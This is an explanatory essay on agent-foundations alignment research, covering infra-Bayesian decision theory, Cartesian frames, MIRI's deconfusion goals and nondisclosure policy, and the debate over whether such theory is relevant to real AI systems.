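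Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda*, set out in 2018, treats alignment as a problem in the mathematical theory of learning and aims at algorithms with provable guarantees. Agents act as well as forecast, so the agenda also needed a theory of action. In 2020, Alex Appel (Diffractor) tried to write a short summary of Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models. The mathematics didn't work in that form, and Kosoy then found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases. After five months of work, the pair published *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* on 26 August 2020. Kosoy contributed almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote everything up.

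In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set $B$ of environments, and an agent that holds only this hypothesis chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{e \in B}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U],$$

where $U$ is utility. Appel and Kosoy give the name "Murphy" to whatever picks the worst environment. An agent normally has many hypotheses and an ordinary prior over them. It finds the worst case within each hypothesis and averages the results by the prior, so it is pessimistic within a hypothesis and Bayesian between hypotheses. Sets of probabilities and worst-case rules were already familiar in decision theory and economics. What Kosoy regards as new is their combination with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes and learns over many steps.

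### Counting what did not happen

Representing uncertainty with a set of distributions causes a problem as soon as the agent observes something. Suppose the agent has Knightian uncertainty between distribution A, which gives some evidence a probability of 0.5, and distribution B, which gives it 0.01. Utility is 0.4 if the evidence occurs and 1 if it doesn't. The evidence then occurs, which favours A by fifty to one.

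If the agent renormalizes each distribution separately, as Bayes' rule does, both score 0.4 and the fifty-to-one evidence for A over B is lost. If the agent only scales each distribution by the probability that distribution assigned to the evidence, A scores $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ and B scores $0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.004$. A worst-case rule uses the lowest score, so B now determines the agent's choices even though the evidence nearly refuted it.

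The low score is misleading because B expected almost all its utility to come from the branch that did not happen. An *infradistribution* keeps track of this. It is a set of pairs $(m, b)$, where $m$ is an unnormalized measure (a probability distribution whose total need not be 1) and $b$ is the value secured in branches that the agent did not observe. The agent scores an option by

$$\min_{(m,b)} \big(\, m(U) + b \,\big),$$

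where $m(U)$ is the expected utility under $m$. To update, let $L$ equal 1 on histories that fit the evidence and 0 on all others. Each pair then changes as follows:

$$(m,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\, mL,\ \ b + m((1-L)\,U) \,\big).$$

In the example, A's $b$ becomes $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and its score is 0.7. B's $b$ becomes 0.99 and its score is 0.994. A has the lower score, so it determines the choice, as it did before the observation. A final rescaling makes a constant utility of 0 score 0 and a constant utility of 1 score 1. This leaves A with a total weight of 1 and B with a weight of 0.02, so what the agent does next affects A's score fifty times as much as B's, which is how Bayes' rule would weigh the evidence.

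The extra term is meant to preserve *dynamic consistency*, which means that a plan that was best before an observation is still best after it. Appel and Kosoy use a game to show how an agent can lose this property. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

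Before the toss, the best policy is always to say "tails", which guarantees an expected 0.5. Matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. Now the coin lands heads. An agent that forgets the other branch sees that each answer could earn 1 or 0, and becomes indifferent. An agent that adds the value of the tails branch (0.5 in COPY, 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS) gets these scores:

| Answer on seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
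|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. The drawback is that updating now depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in the other branch, whereas Bayesian beliefs depend on neither.

One reader asked why an agent that has seen heads should care what its past self thinks. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, and that the guarantees of learning theory are stated from the point of view of the prior. She allowed an exception for cases where the past self has grounds to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, which call for something like Demski's radical probabilism.

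### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

An agent cannot fully model an environment that contains an accurate predictor of that agent. If it did, it could look up the prediction and do the opposite. Kosoy therefore treats decision problems with predictors as a special case of non-realizability.

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor, Omega, offers an agent a clear box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has already put \$1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is in the boxes, but agents that do so leave with \$1,000, while those that take only the opaque box leave with \$1 million.

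Standard reinforcement learning cannot directly express the hypothesis "Omega knows what I will do", because its environments respond to actions, not policies. Appel and Kosoy express it with the *Nirvana trick*. Their hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction Omega could have made, and an agent that acts against the prediction receives infinite reward.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both |
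|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | \$1,000,000 | ∞ |
| Agent takes both | ∞ | \$1,000 |

The worst case is \$1 million in the top row and \$1,000 in the bottom row, so the agent takes one box. A wrong prediction is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right, without needing a logical counterfactual. The agent never receives the infinite reward, so it observes nothing that conflicts with the hypothesis.

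The same method handles counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and, on heads, asks for \$100. On tails, it pays \$1 million, but only to an agent that would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $\frac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000) - \frac{1}{2}(100) = 499{,}950$ dollars on average. An agent that has seen heads and forgotten the other branch considers only the \$100 loss. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value of the tails branch in $b$, so it pays.

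Kosoy at first thought of the infinite rewards as a hack, but she and Appel later found a better justification. If a hypothesis assigns an *empty* set of distributions to an event, it rules the event out, and the minimum over an empty set is infinity, so infinite reward represents an impossible event. The infinite version requires agents that don't randomize, because a randomizing agent would have some chance of contradicting any prediction and would therefore expect infinite reward from every policy.

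A harder case is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. Suppose Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing tests the prediction, and Murphy can choose this outcome without triggering the infinite reward. The theory works only for problems that satisfy *pseudocausality*, meaning roughly that the outcome can't depend on what the agent would do in situations with zero probability. Adding a little noise, such as a small chance that the box is full whatever Omega predicts, restores the right answer. Kosoy thought the available repairs worked but were "a little hacky".

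### Why assume the worst?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, considered the sequence significant progress but did not see why it had to use worst-case reasoning. As far as he could tell, best-case reasoning would give the same results with matching changes to the rest of the theory. Newcomb's problem is an example. If a wrong prediction brings infinite *punishment* and the agent assumes the best case, it again plans as if Omega will be right and takes one box. Kosoy agreed that this works.

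She defended worst-case reasoning on the grounds that it provides guarantees. If an agent can learn a class of incomplete hypotheses and the true environment fits one of them, in the long run the agent gets at least the expected utility which that hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning offers no comparable guarantee. This seems a good answer for a programme that aims at provable safety, though it justifies the rule by what designers want from an agent rather than by what makes beliefs rational. Since the guarantee requires at least one of the partial hypotheses to be true, infra-Bayesianism replaces realizability with a much weaker assumption, that the world has some simple properties the agent can find and exploit.

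Other readers worried that such an agent would be paralysed by remote disasters. One imagined an agent playing a slot machine in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling. Appel answered with a mixed prior: 95 percent on the ordinary game and 5 percent on a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including the meteor. If the worst case under the meteor hypothesis is death whatever the agent does, an action $a$ scores

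$$0.95\, u(a) + 0.05 \times 0,$$

where $u(a)$ is its value in the ordinary game. The second term is the same for every action, so the agent simply plays the game well. A hypothesis under which everything turns out wonderfully regardless would drop out in the same way.

The reader replied that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value even if a meteor is coming, so a worst-case agent would spend a lot of time on them. Appel conceded this for an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about whether there is a meteor. Under the mixed prior, the agent would change its behaviour only where doing so sacrifices little if there is no meteor, for example by phoning its parents. Whether the agent behaves sensibly therefore depends on which uncertainties are given probabilities. Kosoy thought a learning agent can acquire hypotheses that limit the probability of disaster, so that it assumes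 the worst only about what it cannot learn.

### Later results

The authors still endorse the theory but no longer recommend their 2020 sequence as an introduction. They call its notation obsolete and direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, although the old posts contain some results found nowhere else. Gelb works mostly with plain sets of distributions and introduces the more general objects only in the last of five parts. That part treats the opaque, transparent and noisy versions of Newcomb's problem as repeated situations that an agent has to learn, and states a theorem linking good learning to good decisions under pseudocausality.

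Kosoy has since studied what it costs to learn hypotheses that leave things open. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, removes probabilities altogether and lets each hypothesis $h$ assign a set of possible labels to each case $x$. One of her examples is a car whose physics a learner can discover but whose driver it can't predict. The learner also answers with a set, $\alpha$, and its answer is correct if the label $y$ that actually occurs satisfies

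$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x),$$

where $h^*$ is the true hypothesis. Leaving out the actual label is overconfidence. Including a label that the true hypothesis rules out is underconfidence. Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays constant, grows like $\sqrt{N}$ or grows like $N$, depending on the class of hypotheses. With ordinary single-label hypotheses, only constant and linear growth are possible.

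Ambiguity can make learning much slower. A good learner choosing among 1,024 ordinary hypotheses makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake can eliminate half of those that remain. Kosoy constructs a class of $n$ ambiguous hypotheses that can force $n-1$ mistakes, or 1,023 when $n = 1{,}024$. Each hypothesis allows both labels everywhere except at one point of its own, so an unexpected label rules out only one hypothesis.

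For agents that act, Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) analysed a game that she now calls a robust bandit. In each round, a learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees the outcome. Its regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is its reward in round $t$ and $V^*$ is the highest average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. For a large class of these games, Kosoy found a learner whose regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. She did not show that a computer could run it efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case, with linear rewards and constraints, in which an algorithm achieves roughly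 the same regret in polynomial time. They also proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard. A theory that began with the limits of real computers now has an efficient algorithm, but only for a narrow class of problems.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, built for simple problems in which the state never changes. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55 percent, the point above which one-boxing earns more on average. The programmers had given the agent the full structure of the problem, so this did not test learning.

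Their "trap bandit" is more informative. One arm pays out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is risky, while the Bayesian agents have a prior over this.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
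|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution helps an agent only when its prior is wrong, and it protects against badly wrong priors. In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

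### Cartesian frames

Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent reason about a world too big for it to model fully, but the agent still has fixed actions and observations. Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's series, has no fixed actions or observations. Garrabrant took up this problem in October 2020 with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post of a sequence.

A *Cartesian frame* over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function $A \times E \to W$ that gives the world resulting from each combination. When the sets are finite, this is a matrix with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, uses the example of an agent that carries an umbrella ($u$) or doesn't ($n$), while the weather is rain ($r$) or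 sun ($s$):

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \end{array}$$

Garrabrant derives an agent's inputs and outputs from the pattern of the matrix, which doesn't label them. An agent can *ensure* a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and *prevent* it if some row contains no such worlds. It *controls* a fact if it can do both. In this example, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not the weather. An agent *observes* a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option "do the first if the fact is true and the second if not". This agent has no row for "carry an umbrella only if it rains", so it can't observe the weather. Adding that row and its opposite, "carry one only if it's sunny", gives an agent that can observe it.

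Garrabrant proved that, as long as the environment has at least one option, no agent can both control and observe the same fact. If it could, it could choose to make the fact false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false, which is a contradiction. One odd consequence is that if the environment gains a third option, in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls anything, because none of its options guarantees an umbrella.

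The agent's boundary becomes one of many ways to divide up the same worlds. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only question is whether anyone presses it ($P$) or nobody does ($N$). The pair can form a single agent with nothing outside it, or Alice can be the agent and Bob part of her environment:

$$\text{team: } \begin{pmatrix} P \\ N \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{Alice: } \begin{pmatrix} P & P \\ P & N \end{pmatrix}$$

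As a team, Alice and Bob control whether the button is pressed. Alice alone can ensure that it is pressed but can't prevent it, because Bob might press it. Neither the frame with the team as the agent nor the frame with Alice as the agent is more correct. Garrabrant's sequence defines operations that combine agents into teams and split them into subagents. Swapping a frame's rows and columns turns the environment into the agent.

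Time can be derived from the frames in a similar way. A chess player's options are whole strategies, and her opponent's first move isn't observable at the start because her own first move can't depend on it. Treating her first move as part of the environment produces a new frame for the rest of her game, in which his first move is observable. As the game continues, she can observe more of his moves but controls fewer of her own.

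Each frame still takes a division between agent and environment as given and assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options. The framework provides a way to compare different boundaries and to ask which facts about an agent depend on where one draws them. It doesn't cover what the agent will or should choose, and it offers no method for finding agents inside a physical system or a neural network. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented the framework to philosophers as a tool for studying the options themselves, which decision theory usually takes for granted. Garrabrant had by then moved on to finite factored sets, which model how events depend on one another without taking agency as a basic notion. He discussed them on AXRP in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021).

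## Deconfusion, nondisclosure and the dispute over relevance

MIRI intended work such as logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames to achieve *deconfusion*. Nate Soares, its executive director, described this in MIRI's November 2018 research update as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". None of the three includes instructions for building a safe AI system, nor was that MIRI's goal for such work.

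His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides:

$$8 + \infty = \infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad 8 = 0\,?$$

The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused about infinity, but by the age of 20 Soares was not, because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out better concepts. Cantor treated two infinite collections as equal in size if their members can be paired off exactly. The whole numbers can be paired off with the whole numbers plus eight extra objects, so adding 8 doesn't change the size. Subtracting one infinite size from another has no single answer, so infinity + 8 = infinity does not imply that 8 = 0. People can learn this without being as clever as Cantor. Soares's point was that one person can do the hard work of becoming less confused and then pass on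 the result.

He judged MIRI's own work this way. A few years before logical induction, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. He was excited that somebody now could, rather than by any particular theorem or algorithm. Some of his examples involve no mathematics. In 1998, he recalled, even people who later became serious thinkers about AI risk said things like "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a teenager could get past such ideas by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

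Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had made a similar case a month earlier in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue on MIRI's website. It is set in a world where people have aircraft but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth is trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball around a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it never lands. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth agrees but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The cannonball problem stands for the problem of agents that trust their successors, and a puzzle about adding up ever smaller vectors stands for logical uncertainty.

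The dialogue explains well why someone would study a problem that no real system will ever face. It is less convincing as an argument for MIRI's approach, because the reader already knows that a few equations describe how rockets move. MIRI's critics doubted that anything similar is true of intelligence.

### Private by default

In its 2018 update, MIRI also announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

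One reason for nondisclosure was that Soares could not tell whether better ideas about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the rounding error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and it could take five or ten years to find out which.

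This worry also affected how people at MIRI thought. Soares and others noticed themselves flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. Researchers reported that they could think more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private.

Soares also saw little value in sharing early work. He compared it to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. This view is in some tension with the fear of helping AI developers. An idea that is useless today can be dangerous in ten years, but by then it could also be useful to other safety researchers, and secrecy delays the benefit as well as the danger.

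He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get feedback, and people elsewhere would lose the benefit of its insights. He still thought it would speed up MIRI's research overall. Some readers discussed the policy on LessWrong under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the update. Ben Pace, of the LessWrong team, thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for building a research field but made sense for an organisation that cared only about its own research progress. A student writing as TurnTrout, who planned a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had.

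### What the public could see

The policy covered both agent foundations, which MIRI continued partly in public, and a separate set of engineering-heavy projects begun in 2017, whose technical details MIRI did not publish. These projects grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. One goal was to replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks, with something easier to understand and align. Researchers tested their intuitions by building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. These researchers were also seeking deconfusion, but their work needed engineers, whom MIRI found easier to hire than the unusual mathematicians who could do agent foundations.

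Agent foundations had a rough public measure of progress. Garrabrant, who led the research, predicted how much MIRI would achieve in each area in 2018 and later scored the published results. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |

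MIRI cautioned that these scores were not a good guide to its overall progress, because it had kept more of the year's research private than Garrabrant expected. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the shortfall reflects disappointing research and how much reflects secrecy. The score for world-models also leaves out Eisenstat's untrollable prior, which Garrabrant rated a 2 but counted as a 2017 result. Even at the start of the year, though, Garrabrant had predicted at most modest progress in any area. MIRI made no such predictions for 2019 because it could not foresee what it would disclose, so the nondisclosure policy also ended one of the few public checks on its work.

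The 2017 projects did not succeed. In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. Because the details were still private, other researchers could not work out the cause either, or learn much from the attempt.

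This verdict did not cover agent foundations research, which continued. In the same update, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames as its most interesting public work of the year.

### The case for relevance

A theory can make its discoverers less confused without helping anyone build safer AI. The argument that agent foundations would help has four premises:

1. Present concepts of agency and optimization are confused.
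2. Aligning powerful AI requires clearer concepts.
3. Theoretical research can supply them in time.
4. The results will apply to the AI systems that people actually build.

Few critics disputed that there is some confusion. Soares used the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It seems safe partly because it reasons only about a Go board, and some alignment problems arise only when a system reasons about the real world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. A chess program doesn't do it, but a hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits does, despite being badly wrong about the world.

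One reader of Bensinger's post thought that MIRI had caused some of the confusion itself by using "optimization" both for finding the maximum of a mathematical function and for an agent's efforts to change its surroundings, though the two may have little in common. Demski drew a similar distinction in 2019, between "selection" and "control". This seems to be a small example of successful deconfusion with hardly any mathematics.

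Soares argued that alignment requires clearer concepts, using the same example as Demski and Garrabrant, evolution. Evolution works by trial and error, without understanding, and AI developers who also rely on trial and error could end up with powerful systems whose goals nobody chose. The example supports the need for better understanding, but that understanding might come from studying machine learning systems directly rather than from agent foundations.

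How much they can learn that way depends on whether they get to make mistakes. Rohin Shah, one of the main critics, granted that MIRI's strategy looks better if people must get everything right before a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because they can't gather as much evidence beforehand. He still wasn't convinced it was the right strategy. Like Shah, Demski doubted that the theory would arrive in time to affect real AI systems. But he was even more pessimistic about alignment without it, so he worked on the assumption that it would arrive in time.

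### Momentum or fitness

Theory can supply clearer concepts only if there is a good theory to find. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether there is one in a 2018 essay that compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for fitness, even though their field depends on it. They would need to describe an organism's genes, body and whole environment to calculate its fitness from more basic facts.

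Ngo used the term *realism about rationality* for the mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. This mindset makes certain ideas seem natural, for example that there is an ideal decision theory or a simple and powerful theory of intelligence in general. Ngo was sceptical, mainly because intelligence is messy in humans, animals and neural networks. He meant his essay to explain his position more than to prove it.

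Demski replied that he didn't need realism about rationality. He thought rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but fitness is part of the theory of evolution, which explains why living things resemble one another and supports further theories, such as kin selection. If rationality has a theory like that, people who want to align AI should want to know it. This seems right as far as it goes, since a concept doesn't have to be as exact as momentum to be worth understanding.

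In response, Ngo changed his objection, arguing that even if a theory of intelligence exists, it may not make sense in the limit of perfect rationality, just as "perfect fitness" probably means nothing. He thought MIRI was mostly studying that limit, and that studying how intelligence works in practice was a better route to a theory. Demski agreed that the field may have put too much emphasis on the limit, but he didn't accept logical induction as an example, since it is about reasoning with limited computing power. In his view, agent foundations had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. Logical inductors are only partial progress, since their running times are enormous.

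In 2025, Ngo wrote in a comment on an essay by the researcher Alex Altair (Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*) that he now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave no detailed argument there, so his reversal is weak evidence about who was right in 2018, though it does show that the question was still open.

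The other evidence about timing is mostly discouraging. In 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI would resolve enough confusion before anyone built human-level AI. Two years later, slow progress was part of the reason he gave up on the 2017 project. In January 2024 MIRI, the organisation most committed to agent foundations, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Altair, who continued to work on agent foundations, wrote in 2025 that after more than three years he did not yet have a theory ready to test. None of this shows that the theory doesn't exist.

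### From theory to working systems

Shah mainly objected to the premise that the results would apply to real AI. He argued that people build complicated things by stacking one abstraction on another. Someone who writes `x + y` in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about how the processor adds numbers. Search engines can rest on many such layers only because each one is extremely reliable. A less precise theory can still support conclusions one level up, as when natural selection explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But Shah doubted that an imprecise theory could support anything two or more levels up. MIRI's theories would have to reach that far, because they would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AI. He held this view "with weak confidence".

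Daniel Filan, who later hosted the AXRP podcast, accepted part of this. Each extra layer adds another way to fail. If ten independent layers each had a 90 percent chance of holding, all ten would hold with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. But engineers can build in margins for errors of a known size, and a computer can keep working after some of its transistors fail. Filan hoped that mathematical theories of rationality would come with similar margins. Shah doubted they would, because theories of why neural networks cope with new data mostly don't provide useful margins of error.

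Demski suggested that safety might not require so many layers of theory. In computer security, a good argument rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true, and it doesn't need an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that those assumptions would have to be about the system people build, and that MIRI's theories were too far from that system to make anyone confident in the assumptions. This objection is serious for work such as logical induction, but less so for the idea of a mesa-optimizer, which, though also imprecise, is directly about what machine learning might produce.

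Kosoy had a more modest use in mind for a theory of intelligence. She compared it to complexity theory, which rarely supplies the best algorithm for a problem but does show what kinds of algorithm are possible. Cryptographers know which guarantees to expect from a protocol, and engineers must then ensure that the real system meets the theory's assumptions. She hoped alignment theory would serve AI safety in the same way.

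In 2020 Issa Rice tried to identify where the two sides disagreed. Rice distinguished three possible arguments for agent foundations, which participants in the debates often called by an older name, highly reliable agent designs.

- *General clarity*: being less confused helps people notice and fix safety problems, even if no precise theory ever emerges.
- *Building from the ground up*: a precise theory would let people construct an agent that they understand, and would help them understand other agents roughly.
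- *Prediction*: a precise theory would let people take any agent, including one produced by machine learning, and work out how it will behave.

Rice combined them into one logical formula:

$$O \wedge \big(\, I \vee (P \wedge U) \vee B \,\big)$$

Here $O$ means that other approaches to alignment are unpromising, $I$ that even an imprecise theory helps, $P$ that a precise theory of rationality exists to be found, $U$ that it would help to align AI, and $B$ that a precise theory could predict the behaviour of any agent. Only one of the three cases has to hold, but all three require $O$. Someone who expects direct work on machine learning to go well can therefore reject the argument without having an opinion about momentum or fitness. Rice was considering only the strong claim that agent foundations should be the top priority, so the formula doesn't count against treating it as one useful project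 among several.

Rice thought MIRI's statements most often sounded like the case for general clarity, though its comparisons with Maxwell and Alan Turing suggested the case for a precise theory. Shah rejected both. He valued imprecise ideas that are directly about AI, such as the realisation that "just unplug it" is a bad answer, but he thought most agent foundations work was too remote from AI to help in the same way. Daniel Dewey, who had assessed the research for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a precise theory would be useful, because AIXI was precise and didn't seem applicable to real AI systems. Few people defended the case for prediction. Kosoy thought prediction was too ambitious because of Rice's theorem (named after a different Rice), which shows that no general procedure can decide how arbitrary programs will behave.

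The argument resumed in 2025, this time over the role of experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair wrote that the field differs from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. It tries to understand something real, but he found it hard to see how experiments would help, because the powerful agents he wanted to understand did not exist yet. His model was the theory of computation, which people had largely worked out before building modern computers.

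An anonymous commenter replied that humans and current AI models are agents to some degree, and anyone can test a theory on them. The commenter saw little reason to trust a theory about the first dangerous AI if it applied to neither. The commenter also suspected that computation was a lucky case, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Another reader answered that most experiments fail too, and that many basic scientific ideas, including some of Einstein's, began as pure thought.

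Other readers questioned Altair's claim that Turing developed his theory to build better computers, since Turing's 1936 paper was an attempt to solve a problem in pure logic. Altair admitted that he wasn't very confident about this. If the readers are right, his best precedent is pure mathematics that happened to become useful, and the anonymous commenter had warned against relying on that kind of luck. Altair also clarified that he intended to test his ideas against reality once he had a theory that made strong claims, but his reason for waiting gets weaker as AI systems become more capable agents.

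Cole Wyeth, who had studied AIXI's failures with Hutter, had already tried a test of this kind. He predicted that large language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at forecasting the kind of sequences AIXI's prediction method is designed for. In a comment on Altair's essay, he reported that they apparently were. He called the connection "very loose", and it concerns how AI systems learn to predict, not what goals they pursue or whether anyone can trust their successors.
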